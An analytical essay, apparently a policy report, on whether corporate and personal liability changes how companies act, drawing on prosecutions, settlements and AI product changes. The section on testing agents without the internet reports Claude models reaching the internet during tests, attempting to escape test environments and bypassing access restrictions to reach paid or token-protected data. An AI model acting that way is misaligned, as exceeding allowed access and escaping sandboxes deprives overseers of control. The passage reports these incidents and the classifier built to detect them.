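These civil results are a poor guide to how prosecution would affect research. Shareholders can sue over almost anything that loses money, including an honest experiment that failed, while a law like South Korea's applies only when someone gets hurt. An AI executive could not be prosecuted under such a law just for wasting a billion dollars on an unsuccessful training run, so it should discourage ambitious research less than the threat of shareholder suits did. It could still discourage dangerous experiments, such as testing whether agents can attack software, and discouraging them would be much of its purpose.

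The recall result is more relevant, because prosecutors and shareholders could both punish a manager who knew about a danger and kept quiet. But a shareholder's suit over a late recall punishes the delay itself. A criminal law that punished the original harm could instead encourage managers to delay a recall, for the same reason that it could encourage concealment, unless a prompt recall counted as a defence.

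The effect of prison can't be predicted by scaling up the effect of Germany's deductible on executives' liability insurance, because people may respond to even a small chance of prison by refusing the job.

Some evidence from India suggests that personal liability changes what directors do. A reform there made independent directors, who sit on a board but do not run the company, personally liable for fraud, with civil and criminal penalties. Naaraayanan and Nielsen, in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving on Corporate Boards?*, found that more of them resigned after the reform. Some had poor attendance and could be spared, but experts left too. Those who stayed came to more meetings. Judging by how share prices reacted when directors were replaced, the reform left companies worth 1.16% less.

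Resignations were more common at companies with greater legal and regulatory risk, and where directors had less to gain financially by staying. An outside safety expert on an AI company's board has little to gain financially, cannot supervise the engineers herself, and might later have to explain to a prosecutor why she had not stopped them. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would be more likely to stay. A law that threatened everyone on the board equally could therefore drive away some of the people most likely to object to a risky release.

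On present evidence, personal liability makes managers pay more attention to safety. Korean companies hired safety staff, Indian directors attended meetings, and American managers announced recalls sooner when shareholders could sue them. There is much weaker evidence that fewer people get hurt as a result. Personal liability can also reduce innovation, but researchers have shown this only for shareholder suits. A criminal law limited to serious harm, with duties specified in advance, would probably change how an AI company tests and releases its models more than how fast it does research.

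## Who has been punished after corporate disasters?

Executives' fear of prison depends partly on how often executives are imprisoned. American prosecutors usually settle with the company and charge no individuals. In *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, Garrett (2019) counted 497 agreements between 2001 and 2018 in which federal prosecutors settled a criminal case against an organisation without convicting it. They charged individuals in connection with 134 of those agreements (27%). The share was 28% among 169 public companies that faced prosecution, including some that pleaded guilty.

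Only 34 of the 447 defendants were chief executives, so a chief executive faced charges in at most 7% of the agreements. Most of the 34 had already left the company. Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* adds that convicted individuals tended to get light sentences.

The 27% is slightly misleading because about 80 of the agreements came from a single programme for Swiss banks that had helped Americans evade tax, and none of those agreements led to charges against individuals. Leaving them out raises the share to about 32%. In 2015 the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on individuals, but Garrett found no noticeable change afterwards. The department's second-in-command, Rod Rosenstein, later admitted that it had not always enforced the policy strictly, because doing so would have "impeded resolutions and wasted resources".

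### How a company avoids a conviction

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and put the case on hold, often for three years. The company admits certain facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, sometimes under an independent monitor. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps its promises. Otherwise, they can take the company to trial and use its admissions as evidence. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors normally file no charge.

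Congress never designed this system for large companies. In *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, testimony to a Senate committee, Garrett (2023) traced it to a 1974 law meant to let juveniles and first-time offenders earn a second chance. Judges have little say, because appeals courts have stopped them from reviewing whether an agreement is fair or wise.

Prosecutors use these agreements partly to protect bystanders. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* quotes the department's manual, which warns that a conviction can do disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders and employees who did nothing wrong. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002. But Andersen needed permission to audit public companies and lost it because of the conviction. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for public companies that had failed because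 of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none.

The agreements also help explain why so few people face charges. A company can pay and resume business, but a manager who might go to prison has a strong reason to fight the charges. Prosecutors would have to prove to a jury what that manager knew, which is hard when dozens of people each knew a little. Yet a company is guilty only if someone acting for it committed a crime, so most of these 497 agreements imply that an offender went uncharged.

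### Fewer prosecutions

The number of corporate cases has fallen sharply. According to Public Citizen (2025), federal prosecutors convicted or otherwise prosecuted 1,001 organisations during Bill Clinton's second term and 382 under Joe Biden. Deferred and non-prosecution agreements rose from 6 to 74 between the same two terms, which offset only a small part of the decline.

Most convicted organisations are also small. Of the 110 sentenced in the 2025 fiscal year, about two-thirds had fewer than 50 employees and only 7.3% had publicly traded shares, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a longer history by the same agency, reports an average fine since 1992 of more than $9 million but a median of $100,000.

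Prosecutions of people have fallen too. TRAC, a research group that obtains government records, counted 10,269 federal white-collar prosecutions in 1994 and 4,332 in 2024 (*Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention*, 2025). Wiggins and Palma reported in *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) that the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 1986. Nearly all the defendants were individuals, but they include tax cheats and identity thieves, so these totals are a poor guide to the risk of prosecution for the head of a large company.

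However, the Justice Department's Fraud Section charged more defendants in 2025 than in 2024 and indicted three companies after 15 years without a corporate indictment, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Officials have also signalled that they would rather prosecute employees than companies, but they have dropped charges against some individuals as well, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Common Dreams.

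### Thirteen cases in two decades

Prosecutors rarely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine, even though it does not require them to prove that an executive knew about the violation. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched court records and press releases for cases against drug and device executives since 2000. They found 13 defendants from six companies, all of whom pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

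In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive took part in the misconduct, which the doctrine does not require. The exceptions were three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, who pleaded guilty in 2007. Sentences across the 13 cases ranged from no prison to nine months. Daval and colleagues also found that the government excluded some defendants from federal health programmes for up to 12 years. Exclusion could be worse for a drug executive than a short prison sentence, because few drug companies can manage without money from those programmes.

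Such a small number could mean that the law is weak or that prosecutors are unwilling to use it. It could also mean that executives fear the law so much that they seldom break it. Daval and colleagues doubt that fear of the law explains the number, because drug companies broke the law so often. They cite a Public Citizen count of 105 settlements over unlawful promotion. Of the 16 largest between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's came with charges of this kind. Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, to crimes that had continued for about ten years after its executives' convictions.

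That is a good argument that the doctrine does not deter every violation, but it may still deter some, since nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. *No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022) rejects the call for more prosecutions.

Garrett's figures are easier to interpret because a company had already faced a criminal case in each of his 497 agreements, so any threat of punishment had failed to prevent the conduct. Successful deterrence could explain why there were only 497 agreements, but not why prosecutors charged no individuals in 363 of them. That must be due to the law, the evidence or the prosecutors' choices.

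### Five disasters and a settlement

| Case | Harm | What the company paid | What happened to individuals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–09 | 9 deaths, 714 reported illnesses | $12 million to victims, from insurance; the company went bankrupt | Five convicted; chief executive got 28 years | Regulators gained power to order food recalls |
| Upper Big Branch mine, 2010 | 29 deaths | $209 million | Five convicted; chief executive got one year | Stricter rules for repeat violators |
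| General Motors ignition switch, recalled 2014 | 124 deaths, 275 injuries | About $2.5 billion | Nobody charged | GM recalled about 30 million vehicles in a year, for many defects |
| Volkswagen emissions software, exposed 2015 | About 59 early deaths in the US, by one estimate, and more in Europe | More than €30 billion | Engineers and managers imprisoned in the US and sentenced in Germany | Repairs and buy-backs; far fewer diesel cars |
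| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | $2.5 billion in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2025, besides lawsuits | One pilot charged and acquitted | Redesigned software and new pilot training |
| Meta, settled 2026 | Alleged harm to teenagers | Up to $17.1 billion, and over $1 billion more to Texas | No criminal charges | Limits on teenagers' use |

These cases are famous, so they cannot show average effects. Most corporate crimes never reach the news, and disasters prevented by fear of prison leave no record. Chief executives went to prison in two of the six cases, a far higher rate than in Garrett's data. The cases still show which kind of pressure came before which change.

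#### Bosses who went to prison

Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation, which sold peanut paste to makers of biscuits, sweets and pet food. When staff told him that the salmonella results for one shipment were not ready, he wrote back, "Just ship it." Emails like this helped prosecutors prove fraud, so they did not need the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison, and an appeal court upheld his conviction in 2018.

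Prosecutors used the doctrine against Jack and Peter DeCoster, father and son, whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both pleaded guilty and were sentenced to three months in prison. Even those sentences surprised many people in the food industry, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017). They were much shorter than the 28-year sentence because of the difference in proof of what the defendants knew.

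Methane and coal dust exploded at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010. Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had followed the mine closely and received regular reports of its safety violations. A jury convicted him of conspiring to break safety rules but acquitted him of deceiving investors and regulators. The conspiracy was a misdemeanour, so the judge could sentence him to at most a year in prison, which he served. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear his last challenge.

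There is little sign that jailing one executive, Don Blankenship, made other mines safer. American coal mines had 48 deaths in 2010, including 29 from the Upper Big Branch explosion. The other 19 were in line with the next three years, which had about 20 deaths each. Deaths fell to 8 in 2016, the year Blankenship was sentenced, though the number of miners had also fallen by about 40%. They rose to 15 in 2017.

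#### Engineers first

Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. American courts sent an engineer, James Liang, to prison for 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, for seven years.

German courts took much longer. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and another manager two years and seven months, while the other two got suspended sentences. The verdicts were open to appeal. Rupert Stadler, who had run Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, had already confessed in a Munich court to fraud by negligence and received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine.

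American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive when the diesel emissions scandal broke, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024, and the court suspended it because of his health. He has denied wrongdoing. An executive in his sixties weighing a risky decision may reasonably expect to retire before any prosecution ends.

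#### Nobody, or the wrong person

GM's ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some employees knew of problems about ten years before the recall. GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 and dismissed 15 employees, but Garrett (2020) notes that prosecutors charged none of them. Preet Bharara, the prosecutor in charge, explained that selling a car with a deadly defect was not in itself a federal crime. The doctrine prosecutors used to convict the DeCosters, who sold eggs, does not cover cars.

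Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed because new flight-control software, relying on a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. American prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot accused of misleading regulators about the software. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors.

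Boeing's own case lasted far longer. The company signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021. After a panel blew out of another MAX in mid-air in January 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, according to ArcaMax. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge under a new non-prosecution agreement, but warned that the agreement would not ensure the safety of the flying public. An appeal court left the dismissal in place in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

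Shareholders have not held the managers liable either. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit that blamed Boeing's directors and officers for the safety problems behind the blowout (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

The cases suggest that an executive is most at risk of punishment when he runs the business closely and leaves written evidence, as Parnell and Blankenship did. At GM, knowledge of the defect was spread across departments for years. Some AI companies look more like Parnell's and Blankenship's companies than like GM, because a founder decides when to release a model and employees put nearly everything in writing.

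### Groundings, recalls and licences

Regulators' other powers affected the products more than fines did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to redesign the software and retrain pilots before the plane could carry passengers again. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, roughly 80 times the $244 million criminal fine in its 2021 agreement. Boeing also stopped production for several months and restarted planning for a new mid-sized airliner.

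After the blowout in 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 of the planes a month, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025. No fine in any of these cases controlled a company's pace so directly. The grounding also left airlines and passengers without hundreds of planes while engineers fixed one system.

The threat of losing permission to sell cars also got Volkswagen to confess. For more than a year, the company gave regulators false explanations for its cars' emissions. It admitted using software to cheat emissions tests only after federal and California officials said they would not approve its 2016 diesels. At that point nobody had fined or charged it. Money mattered later, when Volkswagen had to pay for repairs and buy-backs, but by then it had already confessed.

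A regulator can order a recall only if it has the legal power to do so and knows about the danger. When the Peanut Corporation's products were making people ill, the Food and Drug Administration could not order food recalls. Congress gave it that power in January 2011, more than two years before prosecutors charged Parnell, so his prosecution cannot have caused the change. GM's regulator could order a recall but did not understand the defect, which GM had concealed. The most it could fine GM for failing to report the problem was $35 million, about two hours' revenue.

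The mine regulator had the power and the information to act. Its inspectors repeatedly closed parts of Upper Big Branch in 2009, and each time Massey fixed the immediate problem and reopened them. The regulator could have applied a tougher regime for mines with a pattern of violations, but a computer error left the mine off the list of candidates.

Independent monitors are harder to judge. GM and Volkswagen each had one for about three years, and prosecutors closed GM's case in 2018. Boeing had none under its 2021 agreement, which it then broke. Two successes with monitors and one failure without are too few to show that monitors work, and Boeing's factories may have been in worse shape. The 2025 agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). Garrett told the Senate that the department should test whether compliance programmes work before it gives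 companies credit for them.

An AI company could face similar orders, such as a ban on using a model until it passes new tests or a limit on how many agents it runs. Such orders would slow the company more reliably than a fine, whether or not the delay was worthwhile. The regulator would need to understand the model well enough to say when it was safe to resume. The FAA took 20 months to clear one piece of flight software, even though it could identify the fault.

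### Meta and the attorneys general

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reached the largest settlement in the table without any criminal case. Four states took it to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 over alleged harm to children. Just over a week later, it settled with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

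Meta will pay a guaranteed $12 billion over ten years under its settlement, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). That comes to $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Meta owes another $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments.

The required changes affect the product more than the sum affects the company:

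- Meta must limit teenagers' use at night and cap their daily time on its apps.
- Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults, with a set level of accuracy.
- Teenagers must be able to switch to a feed that does not use personalised recommendations, and Meta must hide "like" counts for them by default.
- An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents.

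Courts can enforce these limits, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. The auditor has limited power, because Meta can decline its recommendations and the states must apparently keep its reports confidential. The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who did not join the settlement, called it weaker than what his state had obtained.

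The terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe include no penalty for any executive. The states' claims, brought under consumer-protection and children's privacy laws, were against the company. In related suits by families, a federal judge had dismissed the claims against Mark Zuckerberg personally in 2024, ruling that running the company did not make him responsible for everything it allegedly concealed. The day before the settlement, a lawyer asked the head of Instagram in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. If a law punished only executives who knew of a danger, more of them might want their access to such data limited.

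James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, took the settlement as proof that the prospect of paying large sums works. He also mentioned damaging evidence at the trial and a pending California bill, so even by his account money was not the only pressure. Private suits also continue. Fortune (2026) noted that a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google negligent in designing their products and had ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million over one girl's injuries.

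Under the clause about rivals, Meta's limits become stricter once its rivals accept equivalent ones, whether through a settlement, a new law or a verified voluntary commitment. This makes Meta less likely to lose teenagers to a competitor. An AI developer could agree to a safety delay on the condition that its rivals accept an equivalent one.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many claims in the eight states' October suits against OpenAI resemble those in the case against Meta. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, it will probably have to change how it treats teenagers who use ChatGPT, but nothing in Meta's settlement would slow the training of OpenAI's next model.

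## Has liability already changed how AI is deployed?

OpenAI promised improvements the same day a family sued it, and it changed how ChatGPT treats teenagers long before any state sued. Other companies have changed or withdrawn AI products after lawsuits, crashes and regulators' orders. It is hard to tell which pressure caused which change, because a death that leads to a lawsuit also leads to news reports, hearings and proposed laws.

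### Chatbots and teenagers

Character.AI announced new safety features on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. One was a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. Two Texas families sued the company in December, and three days later it announced a separate model for teenagers. But minors could still hold open-ended conversations with its characters for almost another year.

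On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end those conversations for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, linked the decision to lawsuits and regulatory pressure, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentioned pressure from lawmakers. The announcement came a year after Garcia's suit, five months after a judge let most of her claims proceed, and a day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, which in its original form would have banned AI companions for minors. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from the company in September.

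The dates suggest that Garcia's suit alone was not enough to cause the ban. But the suit also helped create the other pressures, because Garcia told her story to legislators and the press. Its total effect was therefore probably larger than its effect as a claim for money. The ban also cost Character.AI relatively little, since fewer than 10% of its users had given an age under 18, according to the company. Some of the others had presumably lied, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check users' ages.

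OpenAI moved faster after Adam Raine's parents sued:

| Date | Event | Days after the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI and Sam Altman; OpenAI promises improvements | 0 |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls | 7 |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC opens an inquiry into chatbots and children | 16 |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces a system to predict users' ages; Raine's father testifies to the Senate | 21 |
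| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls become available | 34 |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins using age prediction widely | 147 |
| 21 April 2026 | Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI | 238 |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman | 279 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | 357 |

The suit probably caused the early changes. OpenAI first responded publicly on the day the family sued (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls*). It announced parental controls a week later (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*), before the FTC's inquiry began, so the inquiry cannot explain that announcement. It may have contributed to the age-prediction system, which OpenAI announced five days after the inquiry began. Gulfshore Business' *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* mentions both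 the inquiry and the suit.

Concern for its reputation is harder to rule out as OpenAI's motive. The family's complaint quoted the boy's conversations at length, and newspapers repeated them, so OpenAI might have acted even if the family could never have won damages. In that case, the lawsuit would still have influenced OpenAI, but through publicity rather than the threat of having to pay.

*OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that parents can set hours when their child cannot use ChatGPT. These controls work only if parents set them up, whereas age prediction does not depend on parents. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) describes the system as estimating whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Adults it mistakes for children get the restricted version, which is one reason some users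 complained. Age prediction can also help a company loosen its rules for adults. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI planned to do this once it could tell adults from teenagers.

None of this visibly slowed OpenAI's launches. The company launched its Sora video app, with parental controls, the day after it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The Sora launch came five weeks after the Raine suit. No published study shows whether the changes prevented deaths. Mathias Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards are still insufficient, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents the family.

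### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, lost far more after a crash than a lawsuit could have cost it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, including by failing to disclose the dragging. Two days after that, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and never resumed it. GM stopped funding robotaxis on 10 December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension.

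Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report about the crash, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. According to press reports, it also settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so these payments together were at most about 0.14% of its investment.

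Losing the permits did much more damage, because Cruise could not carry paying passengers in its main market while a competitor could. GM said it gave up robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand and because competition was growing. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping. GM already had a large business selling ordinary cars, so it could give up robotaxis much as DuPont gave up implant materials. The suspension probably made the decision easier, but GM might have reached it anyway.

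Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operated under the same liability rules and kept its permits. If anything, it is more exposed than an ordinary taxi firm, since it has no driver to blame for a crash. Its paid rides nevertheless doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In September it served the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and within one week in October it added almost 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for ten cities add up to about 3,600 cars (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*), and Waymo has dozens more elsewhere.

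Growth in Waymo's rides has been weaker since the spring. On 17 November the company still put its volume at "over half a million trips each week", although its cars were driving 6 million miles a week, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expected 1 million paid rides a week this year, Sherwood News reported.

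*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter. Ridership dipped during the summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, then reached a record 357,000 rides a week in September. Reported collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. Waymo's record shows that a company can expand quickly while bearing responsibility for its own driving, but not that liability made its cars safer.

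### The Tesla verdict

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

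On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sided with Tesla in July, a month after suing OpenAI over a dangerous product. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The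 U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, objects that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending in August.

Tesla's revenue was about $95 billion in 2025, so the full award is a little less than one day's revenue. The larger threat is the dozens of similar cases that, according to Electrek, are pending. Sixteen verdicts of the same size would equal about a year of Tesla's profit. Tesla settled several other Autopilot suits after losing this one.

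The jury made Tesla pay for a crash in which the driver was looking for his phone, but there is little evidence that the verdict led to a safer design. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, to give inattentive drivers more warnings. Four months after the verdict, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, would let drivers text in some traffic conditions.

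Tesla did change its marketing, but a regulator's order is a more likely cause than the verdict. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. It told Tesla to fix the problem or lose its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada the next month and avoided the suspension. The change came nearly six months after the verdict but only about five weeks after the regulator's order. Tesla also had a commercial motive. It wanted more customers to pay for Full Self-Driving subscriptions, and part of Musk's new pay award depends on how many do.

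### Testing agents without the internet

Anthropic made its changes without a court order. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking records of its own cybersecurity tests. That day it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. Nobody had yet sued Anthropic over those incidents, and members of Congress had not yet introduced the autumn's bills on rogue agents.

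By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Those moves began in April, three months before Anthropic found the incidents, so the incidents cannot have prompted them.

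In October, Anthropic reported milder problems. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company had briefed the White House. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents.

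Legal risk may still have influenced the decision. By October the first suit over the Hugging Face attack was under way, and two senators had proposed making developers criminally liable for hacking by their agents. The company had just told government agencies about unauthorised activity on their websites, so it could hardly ignore these legal risks. But it also had to consider its reputation for safety and its relations with the White House, and some of its staff presumably thought the tests were dangerous.

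The suspension could cause Anthropic to miss problems that customers later discover, because a model that behaves well in an imitation of the internet may behave differently on the real one. It changed how the company tests models, but not what customers can do with them. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had paused some training and slowed some releases, "but neither is stopping".

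### What worries customers

Liability can also slow AI by making customers reluctant to use it. In 2020 the European Commission surveyed 9,640 businesses. Among those that planned to use AI but had not yet started, liability for damage was the most commonly named external obstacle, at 43%. The Commission used this result to support its AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

More recent surveys rarely ask about liability separately. Deloitte's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) surveyed 2,773 business leaders in 14 countries. The most common barrier they named was worry about complying with regulations, which rose from 28% to 38% of respondents in less than a year. That category could include privacy rules and licensing as well as lawsuits. The respondents also worked at companies already trying the technology, so some of the increase may reflect experience with it.

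Businesses often don't use AI for reasons other than liability. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses that weren't using AI in the winter of 2023–24, about four-fifths said that it did not apply to what they did. Many have probably changed their minds since, but a business that still sees no use for AI would not buy it just because Congress had limited lawsuits.

In a 2023 American Medical Association survey of 1,081 doctors, nearly nine in ten wanted assurance that they would not be liable for an AI model's errors. Congress did not provide it, yet the share of doctors using AI in their work rose from 38% that year to 66% in 2024. Doctors may have chosen uses with little legal risk, such as drafting notes, so fear of lawsuits may still have limited the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment.

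Doctors have reason to think about how a jury would treat them. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed the advice than towards one who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar advantage.

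In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a description of a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in his duty.

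| Missed condition | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got little protection from using an AI that made the same mistake, and the differences from the "no AI" column could easily be due to chance. Participants judged him much more harshly when he ignored a correct AI. They were more forgiving when told how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain-bleed case. A hospital therefore has a reason to keep records of its AI system's false alarms.

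These results cover only patients whose illness the radiologist missed, so they don't show that buying AI would increase a hospital's liability overall, though a hospital might read them that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist working alone would miss ten brain bleeds, and that every missed bleed leads to a trial. At a 56.3% loss rate, he would lose between five and six. With an AI system that finds eight of the ten, he acts on six of its warnings and ignores two. He then faces four trials, two in which the AI was right and two in which it also missed the bleed, and would expect to lose two or three. The hospital is better off, even though some of the remaining cases are harder to defend.

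A radiologist who fears a jury may order another scan every time the AI flags something, and when the flag is a false alarm, this wastes money and exposes the patient to unnecessary procedures. The study's participants answered individually after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or debating the evidence, so real juries might give the AI's findings either more or less weight than they did.

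### More lawsuits and more AI

The number of suits against OpenAI has grown quickly. Panzer noted that seven suits had accused the company of psychological harm in 2025. Bernard and Hendrix listed 13 new complaints of various kinds on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, eight from attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, including a proposed class action over children's data. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun adding Dots, its new autonomous agents, to ChatGPT.

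Businesses have adopted AI faster too. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of European businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The prospect of stricter product rules in Europe did not prevent that increase.

These trends show that the present level of litigation has not stopped AI companies from expanding. They are also consistent with the changes at Character.AI, OpenAI and Tesla, which mostly affected who could use a product or how the company described it. Lawsuits may still have slowed deployment, but nobody can observe how far AI would have spread by 2026 if families could not have sued. Deployment also affects the number of lawsuits, because a product with more users will injure more people unless it becomes safer at the same rate.

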